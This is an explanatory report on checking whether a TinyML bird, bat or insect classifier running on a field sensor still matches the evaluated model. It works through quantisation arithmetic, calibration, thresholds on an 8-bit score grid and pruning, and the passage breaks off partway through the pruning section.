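# Verifying that a TinyML classifier in an ecological sensor is still the model that was evaluated

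## What runs on an ecological sensor, and what can differ from the tested model

An ecological sensor records animals while no person is present. Biologists strap sound recorders to trees to survey birds, bats and frogs, and point small cameras at flowers to count visiting insects. Traditionally, these devices only store data, which researchers analyse later in a laboratory. Over the past decade, researchers have begun to move the analysis onto the sensor. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026) reviews 82 studies from 2017 to 2025 that processed data at or near the point of collection. At the smallest scale, the analysis is done by a neural network of a few kilobytes running on a microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a processor with a little memory and draws only milliwatts. Engineers call this TinyML, short for tiny machine learning.

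A network of this kind usually comes with a published score, such as the share of bird clips it detected in a test, and ecologists rely on that score when they use detections to infer where a species lives. The score describes how one model performed on one set of recordings. After the test, engineers shrink the model, convert it, compile it with other code and load it onto a device that nobody may visit for weeks or months. Checking whether the device still runs the tested model involves several questions, which are easier to separate once the hardware is familiar.

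### Why the classifier sits on the sensor

Storing every recording takes a lot of power and memory. Prince, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Acoustic Detection Algorithms on Low-Cost, Open-Source Acoustic Sensors for Environmental Monitoring*, calculated that a recorder capturing bat calls continuously would fill 18 GB a night and drain three AAA batteries in about three nights. Their device draws up to 40 milliamps while writing to the memory card and as little as 5 while listening. In Oxfordshire, a team monitoring the corn bunting, a farmland bird, had to visit its 30 to 40 recorders about every two weeks, mainly because the 128 GB cards filled up, even though less than 10% of the recording time held anything the team wanted.

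Recorders can rarely transmit their audio by radio. Morrison (2026), in *Engineering a machine learning system for use off-grid*, notes that wifi is typically unavailable at off-grid sites, and long-range, low-power radios suit short messages better than audio. Vuilliomenet and colleagues point out that transmission also often uses more energy than computation. The recorder therefore has to pick out the relevant parts of the audio itself.

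### The devices and their budgets

The AudioMoth, an open-source circuit board the size of a credit card, is among the most widely used of these recorders. It costs around $50, and its makers sold over 30,000 in the first four years, according to *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Performance of the Low-Cost AudioMoth Acoustic Recording*. A microphone feeds an amplifier, a converter turns the amplified voltage into numbers, and a memory buffer holds the numbers until the processor copies them to a microSD card (Hill, Prince and colleagues, 2019, *AudioMoth*). Users can replace the firmware, the program that runs the device, over a USB cable. Velasco-Montero, Lozano-Pons and Fernández-Berni (2026), in *On-site acoustic identification of bird species based on a shallow neural network*, replaced it to identify the calls of the lesser kestrel, a small falcon. In field tests, their network identified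 the calls about as well as BirdNET, a far larger bird classifier.

Two kinds of memory limit what such a device can run. Flash stores the program and the model, and keeps its contents without power. SRAM (static random-access memory) temporarily holds the sound buffer and the network's intermediate results, which are lost when the power is off.

The AudioMoth has 32 kB of RAM in its microcontroller and 256 kB of SRAM in a separate chip, though papers report different amounts. The schematic that Hill and colleagues published names the microcontroller, and Silicon Labs' page for that part, *EFM32WG380F256-QFP100*, lists the 32 kB of RAM, 256 kB of flash and a clock of up to 48 MHz. Prince and colleagues, who developed the device, describe the separate SRAM chip. Zabidi, Idris and Idris (2026), in *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers*, use 32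 kB in one place and 256 kB in another, and both figures are right, for different memories. Vuilliomenet and colleagues give 16 kB of SRAM and a 32 MHz clock. Ciapponi, Mannini and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Species Bird Classification on Low-Power Bioacoustic Loggers*, give up to 1 MB and 80 MHz, but they worked on a development board, which may explain their figures.

Three seconds of 16-bit sound at 16,000 samples per second take up 96 kB, so a whole clip has to be stored in the external chip. The smallest bird detectors need less memory than the clip does. DrongoNet-Micro, the 6.26 kB model that Zabidi and colleagues recommend for AudioMoth-class recorders, runs in about 23 kB of memory.

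Ordinary camera traps fire when an infrared sensor detects a warm body, but insects are not warm enough to trigger it. Gardiner, Rowlands and Simmons (2024), in *Towards Scalable Insect Monitoring*, replaced the infrared sensor with a neural network. The camera takes pictures continuously, the network scores each one for the presence of an insect, and the firmware saves those that score high enough. They ran it on a £20 board built around the ESP32-S3, a microcontroller with two cores at up to 240 MHz and 512 kB of on-chip SRAM. Their models have between 94,000 and 411,000 parameters and process roughly two to eight pictures a second. From bench measurements, they calculated that the system would run for 15 to 37 days on a 110 watt-hour battery.

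| | AudioMoth | nRF52840 board (used for TinyChirp, below) | ESP32-S3 insect camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 48 MHz | 64 MHz | up to 240 MHz |
| Flash | 256 kB | 1 MB | depends on the board |
| SRAM | 32 kB on the chip, 256 kB beside it | 256 kB | 512 kB on the chip |
| Power or energy | 5 mA listening, up to 40 mA writing | 42.5 mJ per three-second clip | under 300 mW |

The battery life gained by using a classifier is less certain than the papers' introductions suggest. Ciapponi and colleagues measured a network that distinguishes 70 species and found that it used 77 millijoules and took 1.69 seconds to process each three-second clip. Zabidi and colleagues cite another group's measurements on the AudioMoth, whose battery lasted 210 hours when it recorded everything, 216 when a spectrogram-based network chose what to save, and 241 with the most energy-efficient detector. The saving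 in card space is larger. They project that a 32 GB card would last about 45 days with DrongoNet-Micro, compared with about 28 days with the simple frequency trigger that AudioMoth users have now.

### One clip through TinyChirp

The Oxfordshire team built its own detector. *TinyChirp* (Huang, Tousnakhoff and colleagues, 2024) compares several small networks for detecting corn bunting song. The most accurate one that fitted on the team's board works as follows.

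Each clip is three seconds long and consists of 48,000 numbers. A filter that takes little computation first removes sound below 7,000 Hz and measures the remaining power. If there is almost none, the firmware drops the clip and the processor goes back to idling. The filter is deliberately permissive. On test clips, it passed 99% of the corn bunting songs, along with many other sounds.

A clip that passes goes to the front-end, the code that turns raw sound into the network's input. The front-end slides a window of 1,024 samples along the clip in steps of 256, which gives 184 positions. At each position, a Fourier transform measures the strength of 513 frequencies. The front-end then pools these into 80 bands on the mel scale, whose spacing roughly follows human hearing, and takes logarithms. This produces a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of 184 by 80 numbers, with one number for each position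 and band.

The network treats the grid as an image. Two convolutional layers pass small filters over it to pick out local shapes, and two more layers combine the results into a score between 0 and 1 for "corn bunting". The team converted the network's roughly 25,600 parameters from floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation. The firmware writes the clip to the card if the score is at least 0.27 and discards it otherwise. The team chose this threshold using the training data and a measure that weights missed songs more heavily than false alarms.

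On the nRF52840 development board, the spectrogram took 1,980 milliseconds and the network 406. Together they used 42.5 millijoules, of which the network accounted for 7.2, so most of the time and energy went to a step outside what people usually call "the model". The total of 2.4 seconds was uncomfortably close to the three-second limit, and Huang and colleagues preferred a network that reads raw sound directly, although it found 91% of the songs in the test set against 99% for the spectrogram version. They estimated that saving selectively could lengthen the interval between visits from two weeks to eight if the battery is the limit, or to eighteen if the card is.

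A discarded clip can't be recovered. Prince and colleagues describe the same order of events on the AudioMoth, where detection runs after the samples reach working memory and before anything is written to the card. Once the firmware rejects a clip, later sound overwrites it. If a recorder stores everything instead, someone who trains a better model in five years can run it over the old cards. A filtering recorder's false alarms take up card space and listening time, but a listener can throw them out. The songs it misses are lost, and the card has no record of how many there were. Zabidi and colleagues therefore aimed to find at least 98% of the clips with birds in them and accepted the false alarms.

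That percentage is recall, the share of real events that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real. On 5,000 test clips, half of them with birds, DrongoNet-Micro found 2,458 of the 2,500 bird clips and raised 444 false alarms, so its recall was 98.3% and its precision 84.7%. Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common birds are. Zabidi and colleagues expect the detector's precision to fall to 22% when there are twenty clips without birds for every clip with them.

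Both figures also change with the threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not, because it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive clip above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUC is therefore convenient for comparing networks, but it can't be used to detect a changed threshold.

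### Four questions of sameness

In this report, the trained model is the network produced by training, with floating-point weights. The deployed file is the converted version, usually 8-bit, stored in the device's flash. The firmware build is the complete program on the device: the deployed file, the front-end, the settings and the runtime (the software that executes the file).

Published results can come from a mixture of these. Zabidi and colleagues scored the 8-bit DrongoNet-Micro on test clips and measured its speed and power use on a Portenta H7, whose processor runs at ten times the AudioMoth's clock rate. They also projected its battery life on the AudioMoth, but had not yet ported it to that device. Anyone who now puts DrongoNet-Micro on an AudioMoth will produce a firmware build that Zabidi and colleagues did not test, which raises the question of whether it is still the same model.

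A cryptographic hash offers a quick way to check whether two files contain the same bytes. It is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string (32 bytes in the common SHA-256 standard), and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. If a laboratory hashes the DrongoNet-Micro file before deployment, the recorder hashes its own copy three months later, and the strings match, then the file has not changed. To trust a hash reported from a distance, the laboratory also needs a digital signature, a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message and anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. Remote attestation, a protocol by which a device sends signed evidence of the software it holds, uses both hashes and signatures.

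An identical model file does not guarantee the same computation. The file holds the weights and a description of the layers, but routines in the runtime, called kernels, do the arithmetic. Gardiner and colleagues used a library of kernels for the ESP32-S3 that run three to ten times faster than the standard ones. An engineer can swap one set for the other without changing the model file, and if the two sets round differently, the scores can differ too. Files with different bytes can also perform the same computation. Ciapponi and colleagues ran their network from a TensorFlow Lite file on a Raspberry Pi, a small Linux computer, and converted it to another format for the AudioMoth. The two versions would have different hashes even if every multiplication gave the same result.

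Even if the file and the arithmetic are both right, the network may receive different numbers for the same sound than it would have received in the test. DrongoNet, for example, comes in two microcontroller sizes. Both take a spectrogram of 184 by 16 numbers, but one needs a front-end with a window of 512 samples and the other a window of 1,024. If a developer pairs the larger model with the smaller model's front-end, the spectrogram has the right shape and nothing crashes, but the network runs correctly on the wrong values. Carmantini, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Bioacoustics on Tiny Hardware at the BioDCASE 2025 Challenge*, guarded against such errors in a competition for ESP32-S3 bird detectors by making the feature code numerically equivalent on the laboratory computer and the device.

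Several things can change the audio a sensor records without changing its firmware, so a hash of the firmware would not detect them. AudioMoth users set the amplifier's gain in a configuration program. The AudioMoth board comes bare and needs a cover, and *To Bag or Not to Bag* examines how covers affect its recordings. Slow writes to the memory card can also make the audio buffer overflow and corrupt a recording. *A fully automated framework for acoustic identification and localization of terrestrial wildlife* reports checking for this fault and finding none in its own data.

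Ecologists ultimately care whether the device saves and discards the same clips as the tested system would, and whether it makes mistakes at the published rate. Its behaviour can differ even when the answer to every question above is yes. For example, raising DrongoNet-Micro's threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 lowers recall from 98.3% to 93.8%, although the same file still computes the same score from the same spectrogram. Out of 2,500 bird clips, it would miss about 155 instead of 42. Hashing the whole firmware build would reveal the change if the threshold is compiled into the program, but not if it is in a settings file that the hash leaves out.

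Moving a device to a new environment can reduce its classifier's performance more than editing the model does. Zabidi and colleagues ran the original TinyChirp weights on recordings from Southeast Asia, and they did no better than chance, whereas the same architecture retrained on local sound reached an AUC of 0.98. The test was unusually demanding because a corn bunting detector had to detect any of 1,677 tropical species, but smaller changes in environment also lower performance. The insect models of Gardiner and colleagues had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on their test images, but 0.82 to 0.87 on one field dataset absent from training and 0.59 to 0.69 on another.

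A model can also behave roughly the same after its bytes have changed completely. Quantisation rewrites every weight in the network, yet Zabidi and colleagues found that it reduced their models' AUC by less than 0.12%. Because AUC summarises performance across many clips, the two versions can still give opposite decisions on individual ones. For a rare species, a handful of these flips may make up the whole record.

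## How quantisation turns a trained model into 8-bit integers

After training, a network's weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are precise to about seven significant digits. Quantisation converts both the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values.

Quantisation saves memory by shrinking every number to a quarter of its size. In the smallest bird detectors, this matters more for the activations than for the weights. The first layer of TinyChirp's spectrogram network produces 56,784 numbers for each clip. They take up 55 kB as 8-bit integers but would take up 222 kB in floating point, too much to fit beside the 96 kB clip in the board's 256 kB of SRAM.

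Some newer chips require quantised models. In *PolyChirp*, Duboisset, Dagher and colleagues (2026) extended the TinyChirp approach to ten species and ran some of their networks on an accelerator that accepts only 8-bit integers. Other accelerators can work with fewer bits, but the survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) found that recent applications on those chips all used 8.

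### The scheme, and one weight

The usual scheme comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. A stored integer q stands for the real number

r = S(q − Z)

The scale S is the distance between neighbouring representable numbers. The zero-point Z is the integer that represents 0 exactly. Zero needs an exact representation because convolutional layers often pad the edges of an image with zeros, and an inexact zero would introduce an error there.

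The converter turns a real number r into an integer by dividing it by the scale S, rounding to the nearest integer, adding the zero-point Z and clipping the result, which means replacing any value outside the integer range with the nearest value in it. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT is the current name of TensorFlow Lite) limits weights to the range −127 to 127 and fixes their zero-point at 0. Activations run from −128 to 127, and their zero-point can be anywhere in that range.

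Suppose the largest weight in a filter has a magnitude of 0.635. The scale is then 0.635/127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.3137 becomes 0.3137/0.005 = 62.74, which rounds to 63. The stored 63 represents 0.315, so rounding has changed the weight by 0.0013.

Rounding to the nearest step moves a number by at most half a step, so the error for any weight in the range is at most S/2, here 0.0025. This bound doesn't cover clipping, where the error grows with the weight's distance beyond the range. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) explains that a wider range reduces clipping but increases S, and with it the rounding error.

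### One layer, step by step

The converter can read the range of the weights from the trained model, but the range of an activation depends on the input sound, so the converter also needs sample recordings, called calibration data. It runs these through the floating-point network and records the values each layer produces. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, found that about 100 mini-batches (small groups of examples processed together) are typically enough for the ranges to settle. Zabidi and colleagues calibrated DrongoNet with 500 clips from their validation data, and Duboisset and colleagues used a sample of their training clips.

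The simplest way to turn those values into a range is to take the smallest and the largest. This clips nothing in the calibration data, but it lets one extreme value set the scale for all the others. If a layer's activations run from 0 to 5.1, the scale is 5.1/255 = 0.02. A single loud recording that produced a value of 20.4 would raise the scale to 0.08 and quadruple the largest rounding error.

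Another rule picks the range that minimises the mean squared difference between the original and quantised values, and accepts some clipping. Nagel and colleagues compared the two rules on MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier with 71.72% accuracy in floating point. With only the activations quantised to 8 bits, accuracy was 70.96% under the first rule and 71.35% under the second. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 0.53% and 13.57%, respectively.

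Many networks also use batch normalisation, a training aid that rescales each channel, meaning the output of one filter. It subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β. After training, all four are constants, so the converter can merge them into the layer before. For a layer with weights w and no bias of its own (a bias is a constant added to a filter's sum), the new weights and bias are

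w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In exact arithmetic, the merged layer computes the same function as the original pair. Its weights are different numbers, though, so the deployed file would differ from the trained model even if nobody rounded anything.

The device can now run the layer. For example, a filter might have three weights and a scale of 0.005, and its inputs might have a scale of 0.02 and a zero-point of −128.

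| Weight | Stored weight | Input | Stored input | Stored input minus Z | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3137 | 63 | 1.313 | −62 | 66 | 4,158 |
| −0.635 | −127 | 0.467 | −105 | 23 | −2,921 |
| 0.102 | 20 | 2.004 | −28 | 100 | 2,000 |

The products add up to 3,237. Each unit of this sum is worth 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. The converter stores the bias in the same units, so a bias of 0.043 becomes 430. The total is 3,667, which stands for 0.3667. The original numbers give 0.3628.

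The running total needs 32 bits. A single product can reach 127 × 255 = 32,385, and a 16-bit integer holds at most 32,767, so the sum of two products could overflow. The longest sum in TinyChirp's spectrogram network has 3,168 products and can reach about 103 million, far below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion.

In practice, the kernel multiplies the stored integers without first subtracting Z from each input, then corrects the result by subtracting Z times the sum of the weights, which is known in advance. If the weights also had a zero-point, the device would have to compute a second correction for every clip, because that correction would depend on the input. Google gives this extra computation as the reason for fixing the zero-point of weights at 0.

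The next layer expects 8-bit inputs, so the kernel now has to requantise the total, that is, rescale it and round it back to 8 bits. It multiplies by

M = (weight scale × input scale) / output scale

If calibration gave this layer an output range of 0 to 2.55, the output scale is 0.01, the zero-point is −128 and M is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. Multiplying the total of 3,667 by M gives 36.67, which rounds to 37. Adding the zero-point gives −91, which the device stores as a byte representing 0.37.

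M is a fraction, and many microcontrollers handle fractions slowly or not at all. Jacob and colleagues therefore write it as a number between 0.5 and 1 divided by a power of two, in this case 0.64/2⁶. The device stores 0.64 as a large integer, multiplies by it and shifts the result to the right, which needs only integer instructions. Kernels can round differently at this point.

The last step is clipping, which replaces any result below −128 with −128 and any result above 127 with 127. In this layer, −128 stands for 0, so clipping also applies ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The upper limit, 127, stands for 2.55, so the layer can't output anything larger.

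The layer returned 0.37, although the exact answer, 0.3628, is nearer to 0.36. Rounding the weights and inputs had already raised the sum by 0.0039, to 0.3667, and the last rounding raised it to 0.37. The final error of 0.0072 is larger than half an output step because the S/2 bound applies to each rounding separately. The error carries into the next layer, which takes 0.37 as its input.

### One scale or many

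The example used one scale for the whole filter. A layer has many filters, and whether they share a scale makes a great difference. Per-tensor quantisation uses one scale for all the weights in a layer, while per-channel quantisation uses a separate scale for each filter.

Jacob and colleagues found weight ranges that differed more than a hundredfold between filters in the same layer. If the filter with the largest weights sets the layer's scale at 0.005, a filter whose weights all lie between −0.005 and 0.005 can use only the integers −1, 0 and 1. Merging batch normalisation into the weights can cause such differences, because it multiplies the weights of a channel with a small standard deviation by a large number.

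Krishnamoorthi measured the effect on image classifiers that choose among 1,000 categories. The figures are accuracies with both weights and activations in 8 bits.

| Network | One weight scale per layer | One per filter, zero-point 0 | One per filter, free zero-point | Floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1 | 0.1% | 59.1% | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.1% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 71.9% |
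| ResNet-v1-50 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.2% |

An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. The MobileNets lose accuracy because they use depthwise convolutions, in which each filter processes only one channel and has very few weights, so the filters' ranges vary widely. ResNet, with several times as many parameters, loses very little. In the table, the same trained weights gave either a working classifier or a useless one depending on a converter setting, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that 8-bit conversion is harmless.

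Rescaling weights between layers can also restore a per-tensor model's accuracy without giving each filter its own scale. Multiplying one channel's weights by a positive number and dividing the matching weights in the next layer by the same number leaves the output unchanged, as long as the operation between them is something like ReLU. Nagel and colleagues used this to even out the ranges in MobileNetV2, which raised per-tensor accuracy from 0.12% to 69.91% and left floating-point accuracy practically the same, at 71.70%. Two equivalent floating-point models can therefore differ greatly in accuracy once they are converted.

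Activations almost always share one scale per layer because a filter's sum runs over all its input channels. If each input channel had its own scale, the products would be in different units, and the kernel would have to rescale them before adding them. Each filter's weights can have a separate scale because it is the same for every product in the sum, so the kernel can apply it once at the end. Google therefore specifies a scale per filter for the weights of convolutions and a single scale for each layer's activations. Duboisset and colleagues used single scales for both weights and activations.

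### Rounding after training or during it

Everything so far describes post-training quantisation, in which the converter rounds a finished model. This method needs calibration clips but no labels or further training, so most bird detectors use it, including DrongoNet and PolyChirp. *BAD* (Ciapponi, Martinez Balvanera and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, for a bat detector that occupies 17.2 kB of flash.

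Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training. In each pass, the software rounds the weights and activations as the device would, measures the resulting error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It keeps a floating-point copy of the weights because a typical adjustment is far smaller than one 8-bit step and would otherwise be lost to rounding. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give the training algorithm no direction for adjusting the weights, so the software ignores the rounding during the backward calculation.

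Krishnamoorthi found that post-training quantisation with a separate scale for each filter stays within 2% of floating-point accuracy across a wide range of networks, and that quantisation-aware training narrows the gap to 1%. That is a modest gain for the extra work, but the gain is larger at 4 bits. Jacob and colleagues, who used one scale per layer, had more reason to use quantisation-aware training because simple rounding after training had greatly reduced the accuracy of their small models.

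*On-device deep learning for real-time acoustic monitoring of endangered Bombus dahlbomii* (Chwalek, Kuronaga and Giordano, 2026) describes an insect monitor from the MIT Media Lab. Its network was trained to tell the buzz of a threatened Patagonian bumblebee from that of an invasive relative and from background sound. The network has 158,144 parameters, with 8-bit weights and activations. This 8-bit version classified 86.1% of the test recordings correctly, so the figure already includes any accuracy lost in quantisation. On a MAX78000, a microcontroller with a neural accelerator, the network takes 10.4 milliseconds and 794 microjoules to process one second of sound.

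The method also changes where the activation ranges come from. Jacob and colleagues kept a moving average of the ranges over thousands of training steps. The scales in such a model therefore depend on the whole course of training, and there is no separate set of calibration clips.

### The score falls on a grid

The network's final output is also an 8-bit number. Google fixes the scale at 1/256 and the zero-point at −128 for the sigmoid and the softmax, the two functions that usually produce a score between 0 and 1. Scores therefore run from 0 to 255/256 in steps of 1/256, and can never be exactly 1. DrongoNet-Micro's output is two bytes, one for "bird" and one for "no bird".

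The firmware's threshold of 0.35 falls between two values on this grid, 89/256 (0.3477) and 90/256 (0.3516), so the firmware saves a clip if its score is 90/256 or more. A threshold of 0.348 or 0.351 would give the same decisions on every clip, but with a threshold of 0.352 the firmware would no longer save clips that score exactly 90/256.

Rounding the score alone can also change a decision. A clip that scores 0.3498 in floating point falls just short of the 0.35 threshold, but on the grid its score rounds up to 90/256 and passes. With the same output format, rounding would have the opposite effect at TinyChirp's threshold of 0.27, which is slightly above 69/256. A clip that scores 0.271 would pass in floating point but fail when its score is rounded down to 69/256. Both ranges of affected scores are less than 0.002 wide, so few clips would fall in them.

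A threshold of 0.5 raises a different problem because it equals 128/256 exactly, so it falls on the grid. In floating point, almost no clip scores exactly 0.5, so testing for a score "above 0.5" or "at least 0.5" makes little difference. After quantisation, some clips will score exactly 0.5, and the two tests will treat them differently.

The scores that real clips can reach are usually further apart than 1/256. The softmax's inputs, which come from the previous layer, are also 8-bit numbers, and calibration sets their scale. If that scale is 0.1, the difference between the two inputs changes in steps of 0.1, and near a score of 0.35 each step moves the score by about 0.023, or six grid positions. The smallest possible change in the network's last layer could therefore move a clip's score from well below the threshold to well above it. The bat detector of Ciapponi and colleagues has no softmax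 in its 8-bit part and directly outputs the values a softmax would take as inputs, so the spacing of its final output also depends on calibration.

### What conversion cost the bird detectors

Quantisation reduced DrongoNet's AUC by much less than the 0.5% that Zabidi and colleagues had decided in advance to accept. The two microcontroller models lost less than 0.01%, and the larger DrongoNet-Edge, meant for small Linux computers, lost 0.11% in its worst training run. They also converted a related network with ten different spectrogram settings, and the AUC never changed by more than 0.0004.

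DrongoNet-Micro has only 919 parameters, but it uses ordinary convolutions and no batch normalisation, so it lacks the two features that Nagel and colleagues blame for uneven weight ranges. This may explain why its results differ from MobileNet's. Zabidi and colleagues left batch normalisation out of the two small models because it degrades in 8 bits at that size. They replaced it with a layer that multiplies each of the 16 frequency bands by a learned factor between 0 and 1.

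Duboisset and colleagues did the opposite with SincNet, one of their networks that read raw sound. To make it easier to quantise, they added batch normalisation after every convolution and a version of ReLU that caps activations at 6. Batch normalisation helps quantisation by keeping activations in a narrow range, but it can also make quantisation harder by spreading out the weights once the converter has merged it into the convolution. Which effect is larger depends on the network and on whether the filters share a scale.

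PolyChirp's results are more mixed than DrongoNet's. Duboisset and colleagues compared each network's test loss before and after conversion on detecting whether a clip contains any bird. The loss is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. It changed by less than 0.4 for every network except LEAF, whose loss rose from 0.19 to 1.33. A loss of 0.19 corresponds to a typical probability of 83% for the right answer, and 1.33 to 26%. The converted LEAF did worse than a network that ignored its input and answered 50% every time, which would have a loss of 0.69.

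LEAF replaces the mel spectrogram with a learned front-end. Its 40 trainable filters split the sound into frequency channels, and per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN) then divides each channel by its own recent loudness and compresses the result. The network learns the PCEN settings separately for each channel. According to Duboisset and colleagues, quantising the activations with a single scale does not preserve these learned gains.

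Suppose one of the 40 channels reaches 20 and another never exceeds 0.03. A scale that covers both has steps of 20/255, or about 0.078. Every value in the quiet channel is less than half a step, so it rounds to 0. In floating point, later layers could multiply the quiet channel by a large number and use what it contains, but after rounding it contains only zeros. A separate scale for each channel would preserve it, but the kernels' sums rule that out. DrongoNet's learned factors avoid the problem because none can exceed 1, so no band can stretch the range for the others. Duboisset and colleagues could not run LEAF on any of their devices and left it out of the 8-bit comparisons. The bat detector avoids PCEN for a different reason, the computation and memory it needs, and subtracts a running estimate of the background noise instead.

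Even in the networks that converted successfully, the loss changed by up to 0.4, which is not negligible. After threshold tuning, each of these networks still found at least 97% of the bird clips. Duboisset and colleagues report that conversion to 8 bits shifts the scores, so a threshold chosen for the floating-point model has to be retuned for each backend, the combination of runtime and chip that runs the network.

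The rounding error in a weight is the same for every clip, so it can shift the filter's average output. In the worked example, 0.3137 became 0.315, which is 0.0013 too high. If the input to that weight averages 1.3, as it might after ReLU has removed all negative values, the error adds about 0.0017 to the filter's output on average. Errors from other weights may cancel it or add to it. When Nagel and colleagues subtracted the average error from each layer of an 8-bit MobileNetV2 whose accuracy had been no better than chance, its accuracy rose to over 50%.

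AUC cannot reveal this kind of shift, just as it cannot reveal a changed threshold. If conversion lowered every DrongoNet-Micro score by 0.05 and the threshold stayed at 0.35, the detector would behave as it now does at 0.40, where Zabidi and colleagues measured a recall of 97.1% instead of 98.3%. This would flip 30 of 2,500 clips from detected to missed.

Zabidi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring recall and precision at each threshold on the 8-bit models. Their headline AUC of 0.981, however, comes from the floating-point training runs. The difference is tiny in this case, but the two best-known figures for DrongoNet-Micro describe different models, because the 98.3% recall was measured after conversion.

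### Calibration data as part of the model

Calibration sets the scales, so calibrating the same weights with different clips produces a different deployed file. If the model in the worked example is converted with a different sample of recordings, and the largest input to the filter's layer is 5.3 instead of 5.1, the input scale becomes 0.0208. The filter's stored weights stay at 63, −127 and 20, because their scale doesn't depend on the recordings. The stored bias changes from 430 to 414, because its units include the input scale. The three inputs now round to 63, 22 and 96 steps above zero, and the total is 3,509.

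Requantising this with the same output scale gives 36 instead of 37. Both engineers followed the procedure correctly and neither result is wrong, though 36 is nearer to the exact answer. But their files have different hashes, and the layer produces different outputs for this input.

When the converter sets a range from the smallest and largest values in the sample, a single clip can change that range. A larger sample makes two conversions more alike but doesn't make them identical. Zabidi and colleagues report using 500 clips from the validation data, which is enough information for someone else to build a DrongoNet file that works about equally well. To build one with the same hash, that person would also need to know which 500 clips were used, the rule for choosing ranges, and the converter's version and settings. Zabidi and colleagues converted each trained network twice, first with a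 default conversion at the end of training and then with a stricter one that produced the all-integer files for microcontrollers.

Calibration also limits which sounds the converted model can be expected to classify as the original would. The 8-bit network gives every activation above the calibrated range the same value, while the floating-point network has no practical upper limit. Activations can exceed the range if the calibration clips came from distant birds and the recorder hangs next to a nest, or if the amplifier's gain is set higher than it was for those clips. The 8-bit network may then pass the same number to the next layer for two sounds that the trained model would tell apart.

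## How pruning and memory limits produce a different model

Quantisation stores a network's weights less precisely but keeps all its layers. If the quantised network still doesn't fit on the recorder, or takes too long to run, engineers have to remove parts of it, reorganise how it runs, or design a smaller one. Some of these changes leave the outputs unchanged, while others produce a largely different network with the same name as the tested one.

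### Removing individual weights

Pruning removes weights from a trained network. In the simplest method, magnitude pruning, the software sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, on the assumption that they matter least. It then trains the network further so that the remaining weights can make up for the loss. It can repeat this cycle, removing more weights each time. Wang and Li (2022), in *Keyword Spotting System and Evaluation of Pruning and Quantization Methods*, cite earlier work that removed about 90% of the weights in convolutional layers without losing accuracy.

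Further training is necessary after pruning because a small weight can have a large effect. The filter in the quantisation example had weights of 0.3137, −0.635 and 0.102, so magnitude pruning would remove 0.102 first. But that weight had the largest input of the three, 2.004, so removing it lowers the output from 0.363 to 0.158. Quantising the same filter changed the output by only 0.007. Retraining compensates for the removed weights by adjusting the remaining ones, so a pruned network can differ from the original in every weight.

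When pruning leaves scattered zeros, it saves a smaller share of memory than the share of weights it removes. An 8-bit weight takes up a byte even when it is zero, unless the file leaves out the zeros and records where the other weights belong. A common format stores a two-byte position with each one-byte weight, so each remaining weight takes up three bytes. A layer with 75% zeros therefore still needs about 75% of its original space, plus a little to mark the rows. Daghero, Jahier Pagliari and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Software Kernels and Hardware Extensions for Efficient Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, put the saving at less than 25%.

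Zero weights save little time either, because an ordinary kernel still multiplies by them. Wang and Li pruned a network that recognises four spoken words on a 216 MHz microcontroller, and the share of zeros hardly affected its running time or power use. Adding a check that skipped zero weights could slow the network down. The check saved time only after they rearranged the loops so that one check skipped every multiplication involving a given weight, and only when more than 80% of the weights were zero. Many microcontrollers also multiply several pairs of numbers in one instruction, which takes just as long if one of the numbers is zero.

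Daghero and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps exactly one weight in every group of 4, 8 or 16. In a group of four, storing the position of the remaining weight takes only two bits, so that version needs 69% less memory for its weights. Convolutional layers ran 1.1 to 1.85 times as fast on an eight-core chip with kernels written for the purpose, which a standard runtime does not have.

Skipping multiplications can save time on very simple chips such as the MSP430, a microcontroller that can't multiply several pairs at once. *UnIT* (Neth and Kaur, 2025) describes software for this chip that selects which multiplications to skip for each input as the network runs. It took 27% to 84% less time than networks pruned during training, and accuracy stayed within 7%. The method needs no retraining, so the weights in the model file can stay the same even though the device computes different scores.

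### Removing whole channels

Structured pruning removes entire filters. Busoye, Busoye and Eigbe (2026), in *Deep Microcompression*, rank each layer's filters by the square root of the sum of their squared weights, delete the lowest-ranked ones and retrain the network. Deleting a filter also deletes its output channel, along with the weights in the next layer that read that channel. This leaves a smaller, dense network that ordinary kernels can run.

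The first layer of TinyChirp's spectrogram network has four filters of nine weights each. Deleting one filter removes its nine weights and its bias, plus 36 weights in the second layer. That is only 46 of the network's 25,558 parameters, but the first layer's output shrinks by a quarter, from 56,784 bytes to 42,588.

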